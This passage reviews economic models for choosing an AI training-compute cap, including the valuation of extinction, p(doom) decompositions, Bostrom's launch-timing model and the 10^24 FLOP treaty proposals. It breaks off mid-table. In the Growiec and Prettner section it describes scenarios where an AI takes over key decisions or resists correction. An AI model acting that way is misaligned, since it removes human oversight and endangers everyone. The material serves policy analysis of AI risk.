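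Chevalier also points out that a country gets only part of the benefit when it reduces a global risk. Americans who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves and those around them, but safer AI would protect everyone, including countries that paid nothing for it. Those countries might take more risks with AI if the United States restrained its own developers.

Jones does not seem to have replied to Chevalier in print. In January 2026 he repeated his main conclusion to Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's publication, saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He had raised a similar doubt in *The A.I. Dilemma*, but expected it to favour caution. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same, but many people think the first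 is worse. Correcting for this could make extinction count for more or less than 8 billion deaths, and probably for more if one cares about future generations.

Other finite prices are much lower. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate by Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, about 150 times as much. Two people could therefore agree on everything else in a compute-cap calculation and still use finite values for the loss, L, that differ by a factor of 150.

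### Growth after an AI takeover

Jones treats the danger as a single event. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide it into stages. "p(doom)" is a popular name for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster. They suppose that an AI able to do all valuable work better than people arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI will resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. So

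p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept, without trying to estimate the true p(doom). They assume that growth stays at 1.75% a year unless AI takes over. The table shows their results for 30% growth after a takeover and a 3% discount rate.

| η | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, the earliest acceptable date |
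|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer η = 1.5 and say that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. At that value, their planner accepts far less risk than Jones's, in large part because of how they value survival. In their utility function, life has zero value when consumption is at subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. This makes a year of life worth some 430 times yearly consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Utility has an upper limit when η is above 1, and in their model people are already so close to it that higher consumption adds little. If we put Jones's 6 into the same calculation, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

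They also calculate what people would pay to remove the danger, using logarithmic utility to keep the estimates conservative. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever. If there were also a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later, they would give up 93.9%. If both chances were 1%, they would give up about 25%.

Because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% of it would set people back only about seven years. They would be poorer than today for those seven years, then richer. With slower growth they would stay poorer for longer, though the largest sacrifice they would accept would also be slightly smaller.

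Both teams assume that a misaligned AI would be disastrous. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones takes this harm for granted, an objection that concerns the probability of catastrophe. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that a goal expressed only as consumption, utility or survival omits much of what would make life good after AGI. Including what is omitted could raise or lower L, since a world in which people survive with no say over their future might be nearly as bad as extinction, or much better.

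### Speed limits and risk ceilings

None of these models sets a compute cap. Jones's models solve for how long to run AI, whether to adopt it, or how much to spend on safety, while Growiec and Prettner's compares a world with an AI takeover to one without. Deriving a cap from them would require knowing how the benefits and the risk change with training compute, and nobody has measured either for a given number of FLOP. For example, if a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, a looser cap that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction is worthwhile only if it permanently raises consumption by at least about 6%.

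Lashkari also questions whether spending on safety and slowing AI down are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast AI develops. Several papers from 2026 study the pace directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator who doesn't know what an AI company has learned about the dangers of its technology, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The regulator can best guard against the worst case by limiting how far the company may scale at each date and revising the limit as evidence arrives. A compute cap could work this way, but the paper does not estimate how high it should be.

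Companies that care only about profit may not slow down without a regulator, even though a catastrophe would end their profits too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two such firms and finds that under some conditions the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. A firm that counts only its own lost profits uses a much smaller L, the loss from a catastrophe, than society would.

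Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets a limit on risk instead of putting a price on extinction. A regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival country cannot take the lead. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research reduces the danger quickly enough. In Gan's example, the most advanced AI starts out with 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers have to halve its risk almost six times. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay the regulator has 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

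Under one policy, the company starts by doing only safety research and then repeats the original path of development. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing, the company can later repeat that path with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety research. In the least favourable case in which this policy still works, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

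Gan's model, like Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, treats delay as useful only if it makes AI safer. But Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and never converts one into the other. The choice of a 1% ceiling still depends on a judgement about how bad extinction would be.

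## 2023 to 2026: a cap at 10^24 FLOP and the case against waiting

Several proposals set the same compute cap, 10^24 FLOP, without deriving it from models like these. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. Governments would review the ban's threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to lower it as better algorithms made smaller systems more powerful. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks.

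Miotti's draft does not estimate the danger onset. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, recommended the same cap and described it as "around the size of ChatGPT". A cap at that level would have stopped developers from going much beyond a system the public was already using.

Scher and colleagues kept the 10^24 FLOP cap in their 2025 draft treaty, which appeared in proceedings in July 2026. The treaty would also prohibit post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP. Training between 10^22 FLOP and the cap would need approval. Governments could agree on exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

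The two treaties set the same cap (x = 24), but the forgone benefit, K, is larger under Miotti's 2023 treaty. It bans possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, so adopting it now would take away the leading models that people already use. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let people keep those models.

### How far the cap is below the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared 10^24 FLOP with the training compute of two models near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much and gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

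The gap has since widened. By Sacks's estimate, the leading models now use a thousand times as much training compute as the cap allows, and at the same price per operation each would cost about a billion dollars to train. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the training compute of frontier models grows a thousandfold in a little over four years.

Developers now get more out of the same compute than they did in 2022, so the cap would not return AI to that year's level. The institute cites a threefold yearly fall in compute needs. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2026 can match one of about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP from 2023. If algorithms kept improving this fast under the cap, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^27 models in a little over six years. How strict the cap is therefore depends heavily on whether the treaty's limits on research are effective.

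### Fog, a cliff and a gamble

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a low cap mainly because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Scaling laws relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, so developers can use them to forecast the results of a large run from smaller ones. But these laws do not show when better prediction becomes a dangerous ability, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute thinks forecasts might become more reliable if a halt actually froze progress on both. Governments could then adjust the thresholds and relax a cap that had been too strict.

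The institute also thought that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but might be close. AI companies had said they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The institute set the cap well below the frontier to leave a margin. Anyone who wanted to rely on its judgement today would have to reassess the danger for much larger models.

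The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The analogy supports precaution but not a specific cap, which practical considerations helped to determine. The institute expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force. Better algorithms would make every training run more capable in that time, which favoured a lower cap. The need for monitoring favoured a higher one, because inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips than 1,000.

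The institute set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and no lower, so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the size at which the treaty's monitoring begins, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24.

The case for the cap does not depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls its proposal a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP, using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. It also gambles on leaving runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, though somebody might combine them with illegal research. The institute accepts both gambles partly because a lower cap would give up more of AI's benefits. A person who thought extinction infinitely bad could not accept either gamble in return for finite benefits.

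Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but they defend this by comparing finite losses. Societies take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 0.1% chance of 8,000 deaths is 8 expected deaths, while a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths is 800 million. If 8 expected deaths justify costly precautions, 800 million surely justify very costly ones.

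This comparison supports a strong response, but it doesn't show that the cap should be 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^23 or 10^25. Choosing between them requires estimating how much each cap would lower the 10% and what would be given up under it, and neither document does this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the thresholds its current best guess and says it is not tied to them.

### The patient who will die anyway

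Slowing down in the face of uncertainty is sensible when stopping is fairly safe, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that humanity's current position is not safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He compares humanity to a patient considering an operation that might kill them immediately, but without which they will die of heart disease.

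In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. He counts only people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

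(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97%. This is the formula G/(G + L) from the discussion of Jones's models, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. Extinction costs so little here because each person loses only the rest of an ordinary life, and nobody else counts.

The result depends almost entirely on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Discounting at 3% a year also lowers the highest acceptable risk, from 97% to 44% by Bostrom's formulas, because 1,400 years of life are then worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18.

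### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r the continuous rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Bostrom's equations imply that people maximise their life expectancy by launching as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current value each year. Waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. Those deaths reduce expected survival by 1.25 points, more than the lower risk adds, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, which far outweighs the loss from those deaths.

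| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the case that shows 31 here. A reader who recalculated the table found the slip, and the paper's own formula confirms the longer figure.)

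Long waits are best when the risk starts high and falls at a moderately slow rate. A long wait is unnecessary if rapid progress soon makes the launch fairly safe, and it achieves nothing if there is no progress. Even the best plan can leave an alarming risk, such as the 19% in the third row.

Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn: a 3% discount rate, life after the launch that is twice as good as today's, and mild risk aversion about years of life. The next table shows each step for a starting risk of 50%.

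| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And mild risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, the recommendation ranges from launching immediately to waiting a generation, but it hardly changes at faster rates. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest is therefore fairly robust within his framework if safety research cuts the risk by at least about a tenth each year, though nobody has measured the actual rate.

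### When to pause

The pace of safety research may vary. Bostrom expects the fastest progress after developers have built a system that can do general human-level work (AGI) but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years nearly halve the risk, while the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

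If people in this model can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it is often best to hurry and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if AGI would normally take five years and the risk at the start is 20%, they should build it immediately if they can, then pause for 1.3 years.

He also considers tests that give imperfect information about how dangerous a system is. With such tests, letting the launch date depend on the results works better than fixing it in advance. In one scenario, testing delays the launch by an average of a year and a half and lowers the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In others, testing brings the launch forward, because a system that keeps passing needs less extra work.

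A cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop development long before this final stage, at a point where waiting adds less safety in Bostrom's model. But the model assumes that the danger comes at launch and that researchers can keep a finished system under control while they study it. If nobody can contain such a system, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears, a pause after training would come too late, and researchers would not make the rapid progress that Bostrom expects from studying it.

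Other medical progress would strengthen the case for waiting. If death rates fell to 0.07% a year before any launch, people could survive the delay without superintelligence. With a discount rate of 1.5%, a starting risk of 50% and the same pattern of safety progress, the best pause then lengthens to 15 years. Some readers objected that the paper treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Others said it should have considered preserving the bodies or brains of people who die in the meantime. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would favour later dates, but thought few people would choose to be preserved.

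### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work, along with "arcane" considerations such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility of infinite value. Future generations had been central to his earlier writing. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred times the value of a million lives. That implies a loss from extinction, L, of at least 10^16 lives. The 2026 paper counts only the remaining years of about 8 billion people, so the two values of L differ by a factor of more than a million.

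Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the recommended wait. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. So even on the paper's own assumptions, people now alive would give up fairly little for a large cut in the risk of extinction.

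For humanity as a whole, ordinary deaths matter much less, because new people are born. Waiting does harm mainly if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the danger from AI against this background danger and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

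Counting future generations can make the best delay much longer, but it stays finite as long as waiting carries some danger of its own. Suppose other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them. If the AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits 29 years, until the risk is 0.9%. If the other dangers are ten times greater, the best wait is about 8 years.

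Some people reject the case for delay even when they count the distant future. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that if AI replaced humanity, it could build an advanced civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid impact might leave the long-term future empty. This argument lowers L only for someone who thinks that the lives of those AIs would have value, and that an AI willing to wipe out humanity would fill the universe with good lives.

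### Preferences and consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that the answer would be 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, but it seems plausible. A planner who overrode such preferences would be extremely paternalistic.

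Bostrom discusses the view that a human life is like a cup that about seventy years can fill, which would limit the gains from living longer. He accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later, but he rejects it because people may dislike the idea of great age mainly for the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He also thinks that people's concern for their children and grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels their concern for their parents and grandparents, which favours speed. But these concerns cover only people already alive, and a person's wish for humanity to continue gets no weight.

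Häggström considers consent the most serious omission. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. An expected-value calculation doesn't include this requirement, even though a launch that raised everyone's life expectancy could still wrong the people who weren't asked.

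Another reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says p could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies then scores the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that bargain monstrous. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think the gamble even worse, since the bargain guarantees survivors. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the threshold for a gain in life expectancy, not an acceptable level of risk, and that his later models include more of what matters. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same.

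Häggström complains that this kind of caveat lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that his numbers seem to support. Bostrom writes that the analysis supports no particular policy on its own, and he has defended it as a normal philosophical exercise in working out what one moral view implies. But his conclusion calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people do not count. A policymaker who read only that sentence would miss the assumption on which the argument mostly depends.

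### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom also objects to caps because a pause might fail or do harm, and this objection does not depend on ignoring future people. Developers could move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. He thinks a well-verified international ban could avoid some of the military dangers of a national one, but would be more likely to become permanent because nobody anywhere could continue the work.

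Scher and colleagues designed their treaty with several of these problems in mind. It covers research as well as training, tracks chips, and aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. They concede that it creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. One of Bostrom's readers replied that most of his examples describe pauses that fail, and so count against bad pauses rather than good ones. That is true, but governments have to choose before they know which kind they will get. In the total-cost formula, a chance of failure means a strict cap lowers F by less than its supporters hope, and oppressive enforcement would add to K.

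A long delay doesn't require a fixed cap. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project was calling for governments and developers to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence could otherwise arrive now, that would be a 14-year delay. In Bostrom's simple timing model, this is almost exactly the best delay for people now alive if the risk starts at 80% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the same delay reduces their life expectancy by about 15% and lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to under 5%.

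## What very large and unbounded losses do to the cap

The 10^24 FLOP proposals and Bostrom's argument against long delays both involve comparing finite losses. Justifying a compute cap near zero would require a far larger loss, or an infinite one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies probability by average loss, as the total-cost formula does, but only when that average is finite. Whether it is finite depends on which losses people count.

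### Where an unbounded loss could come from

Killing everyone alive would be a finite loss of about 8 billion lives, although death tolls can look unbounded in the data. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The raw numbers suggest an infinite average, which is impossible with a finite population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore used a formula that barely changes ordinary death tolls but stretches those near the world's population towards infinity. They fitted a tail with an index of about 0.6 to the transformed numbers, then converted the result back to deaths. This gave an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a sample average of 4.9 million in the raw data.

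Even that fat tail is disputed. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that other distributions could explain them equally well, including the lognormal, whose average is finite even with no limit on deaths.

The same limit applies to AI. Suppose an AI disaster kills at least a million people, and larger death tolls follow a Pareto tail with an index of 1, up to the whole population of 8 billion. The average is then about 10 million deaths instead of infinite, and a tenth of it comes from the 1 in 8,000 chance that everybody dies. The average loss can therefore be infinite only if it includes future generations, outcomes worse than extinction, or some other kind of damage.

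Estimates of the number of future people are enormous but finite. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 10^14 future people. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates about 10^30, mostly digital people in a civilisation that has spread through space. On extremely pessimistic assumptions about such a civilisation, the estimate is still about 10^28.

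The average could become infinite if people do not know how dangerous the future is. In Thorstad's simplest model, a known 1% risk of extinction per century gives humanity 99 more centuries on average. If instead every level of risk between 0% and 100% is equally likely, the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of centuries is infinite. In Weitzman's theorem, uncertainty about a scale similarly turns a thin tail into a fat one. But here too the infinity depends on the remotest outcomes. If humanity cannot last more than a billion years, the average is only about 16 centuries.

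Discounting future lives would also keep L finite, unless the population grew as fast as the discount rate. With 100 million births a year and a 5% discount rate, all future people count for as much as 2 billion people born today. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) objects that at this rate one person alive now is worth more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now.

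Others would leave out future generations because they hold a person-affecting view. On this view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. L then includes only losses to people already alive. Greaves and colleagues add that someone who expects future lives to be bad overall might even think extinction less bad than survival. The largest estimates of L therefore depend on a moral view that many people reject.

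Some futures could be worse than extinction. Researchers use the term "s-risk" for the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, but finds it plausible that some futures would be far worse than typical ones. Losses could then have a fat tail, with extinction somewhere in the middle of the scale. The average loss would be infinite only if the amount of suffering had no limit and the probability fell slowly enough as the amount increased.

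### Heavy-tailed losses short of extinction

Most losses from AI so far have been small, but the largest are growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% in total. Over a similar period, the most serious cases went from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to false AI search results that cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, then to lawsuits over deaths.

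Trout and colleagues warn that if people make little effort to control the worst risks, losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. Insurers normally protect themselves by selling many policies, but this fails when one loss can exceed all the premiums. More than 80% of deployments also depend on three model providers, so a single fault could affect many customers at once. The warning is reasonable, but a handful of lawsuits is too little data to estimate how fat the tail is.

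*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for insuring a risk. Insurers can meet this criterion even when the possible loss is unbounded by limiting what a policy pays, which leaves everyone else to bear any loss above that limit.

We can learn more from expert surveys about the probability of large losses than about their maximum size. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. These estimates don't determine the shape of the tail. If there is a 10% chance of losing more than $100 billion, the chance of losing more than $10 trillion is 0.1% with a tail index of 1, but 0.001% with an index of 2.

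Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a fat tail from theory. In this model, some parameter of an AI system, perhaps its compute, varies at random. There is no loss while the parameter is below a critical value, but above it the system jumps to a harmful state. In one version, the damage is proportional to 1/d^s, where d is the distance past the critical value. The chance of landing within a small distance d past the critical value is roughly proportional to d, so the chance of damage above y falls as y^(−1/s). This is a Pareto tail, and its mean is infinite if s is 1 or more.

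But in that version the narrowest crossing does the most damage, which is hard to believe of AI. In another version, the jump grows as the square root of d. The average damage is then finite unless the parameter itself has a very fat tail, and a compute cap would limit the damage by limiting d. Perrier has no data on which version is more accurate.

Carpenter and colleagues say that the tails are unknown for each kind of AI catastrophe they list, from sabotaged power grids to engineered diseases. They also warn against what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. They still assume a finite average loss in their own model. Since nobody has measured the tail, the best an analyst can do is try many values of L and see how the cap changes.

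### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that each tenfold tightening of the cap costs the world the same amount of benefit, v. Let R be the loss from catastrophe as a multiple of that amount, so R = L/v. Loosening the cap slightly is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit exceeds the extra expected loss. At the best cap the two are equal, which means that

f(x) = 1/R

where f(x) is the probability density of the danger onset, or the rate at which F(x) rises with x. A larger R pushes the cap down to where the density is lower.

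In this example, the danger onset follows a normal distribution in x with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2. The most likely onset is then 10^28 FLOP, about ten times the compute of today's leading models. The comparison is a double-exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. It consists of two exponential curves back to back, so below 28, each step down of a given length cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows only how the calculation behaves.

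| R | Best x, normal | Remaining risk | Best x, double exponential | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.1 | 0.7% | 23.0 | 1.4% |
| 10^4 | 20.2 | 1 in 21,000 | 16.4 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10^6 | 18.1 | 1 in 2.6 million | 9.9 | 1 in 700,000 |

The two curves give almost the same cap when R is 100, but their caps differ by a factor of more than 100 million when R is a million. The double exponential would then limit training to about 8 billion operations, which a single A100 chip performs in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

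The lower tail of the danger onset therefore matters as much as the size of the loss. The chance that the onset is below 10^24 FLOP is 2% under the normal curve and 3% under the double exponential, and few people could say which figure was closer to their own opinion. The chance that it is below 10^20 is 1 in 32,000 under the normal curve and 1 in 570 under the double exponential. Both tails shrink at least exponentially in x, so neither is fat. A fat tail would lower the cap even faster.

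The cap falls to a single operation when R is about a billion under the double exponential, and about 2 × 10^43 under the normal curve. A finite loss can therefore produce a cap that is zero for practical purposes, but how large the loss must be depends on probabilities that nobody can observe. Much smaller losses are enough to justify the cap in the treaty proposals, since x = 24 is best when R is about 37 under the normal curve or 48 under the double exponential. If R is below 5, tightening is never justified under the normal curve.

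Counting future generations can greatly raise R. Suppose R is 100 when only the 8 billion people alive today count. Adding 10^14 future people raises it to about a million, and adding Newberry's 10^30 raises it to about 10^22. With 10^14 future people, the cap is 10^18 FLOP under the normal curve and about 10^10 FLOP under the double exponential. With 10^30, the cap is about 10^8 FLOP under the normal curve and far less than one operation under the double exponential.

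This assumes that v stays the same, which is doubtful for a permanent cap, because future people would also lose the benefits of the forbidden systems. If L and v both grow in proportion to the number of people counted, R does not change, and neither does the cap. Astronomical numbers of future people favour a strict cap mainly if the cap is temporary or AI would add little to their lives.

### If the loss is infinite

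Every cap carries some risk on both curves, so an infinite L leads to the last of Millner's three cases, in which the ordinary calculation cannot rank the caps. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe the same difficulty in ethics. If the future contains infinite value, many theories on which people should care about the long term seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

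Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad can add a rule to minimise its probability first and use the benefits of AI only to break ties. Under either curve, tightening the cap always lowers that probability, so the rule selects the strictest cap available. People would have to give up all the remaining benefits of AI to reduce a risk from 10^-30 to 10^-31. The rule is consistent, but it is a moral premise that expected-loss reasoning does not supply, and a person could reject it while still believing that extinction is infinitely bad.

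### Compute levels known to be safe

The two curves also give a small chance of catastrophe to a training run of 10^10 FLOP, even though developers have trained far larger systems without one. If we knew that no system trained with 10^24 FLOP or less could cause a catastrophe, the best cap would never fall below 10^24 FLOP, even if L were infinite, because a stricter cap would not reduce the risk. All six caps in the table would rise to exactly that level.

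If the safe level were 27, roughly where Sacks puts today's leading models, all six caps would rise to 27. The calculation would then support freezing AI at its present level rather than a thousandfold below it. This recommendation depends on whether current systems are safe in this sense, and the fact that they have caused no catastrophe so far does not prove that they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that researchers understand the effects of the main training run fairly well, but are much less sure how a model's abilities change with further training or with more computing power during use. Either could make a model that is harmless today harmful.

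Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be certain enough for F(x) to be exactly zero. Wilkinson describes a theory on which a person's evidence includes everything they know, so anything they know to be false has a probability of zero. On a rival view, only impossible things have a probability of zero, so no training run is certain to be safe, and an infinite L removes the lower limit on the cap. With a finite L, the disagreement hardly matters. If R is a million and the chance of a danger onset below the supposedly safe level is one in a trillion, removing that chance is worth only a millionth of v.

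Better algorithms lower the safe level. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a safe level of 24 drops to about 21.6 after five years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to prevent this drop by letting monitored training runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would treat the use of a newer algorithm as a breach of the research restrictions. The institute admits that large secret clusters would still be a problem.

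### A floor that chooses the cap

A probability floor also keeps a huge loss from pushing the cap down indefinitely. If people treat every F(x) below the floor as zero, then when L is huge, the best cap is the loosest one with F(x) below the floor.

| Probability floor | Cap, normal | Cap, double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| 10^-4 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 10^-6 | 18.5 | 9.4 |

Once L is large enough, the floor determines the cap, and the exact size of L no longer matters. Lowering the floor from 1% to one in a million tightens the cap by a factor of about 70,000 under the normal curve and about 10 trillion under the double exponential. The old objection that any particular floor is arbitrary is therefore serious here. The Center for Reducing Suffering also raises it about s-risks. A floor as high as 1% would also let people ignore a risk of just under 1% that everyone dies,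 which amounts to almost 80 million expected deaths.

Safety engineers often set a limit on risk without calling it a floor. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should put bounds on the probability and size of the worst outcomes, because an average is a poor guide when the tail is long. It cites nuclear regulators, who require several independent layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty. This is good advice for designing a reactor or testing a model, but a government that used such a bound to set a compute cap would still have to decide what probability was low enough, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

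### When a strict cap adds risk

In the cases so far, tightening the cap has either lowered the total risk of catastrophe or left it unchanged. But a strict cap might also create dangers, such as the secret military programmes that Bostrom worries about. The next table uses the three caps from the opening example and adds a hypothetical risk of this kind to the two tighter ones.

| Cap | Benefit forgone | Original risk | Added risk | Total risk | Total cost if L = 1,000 | Total cost if L = 1 million |
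|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% | 41 | 31,010 |
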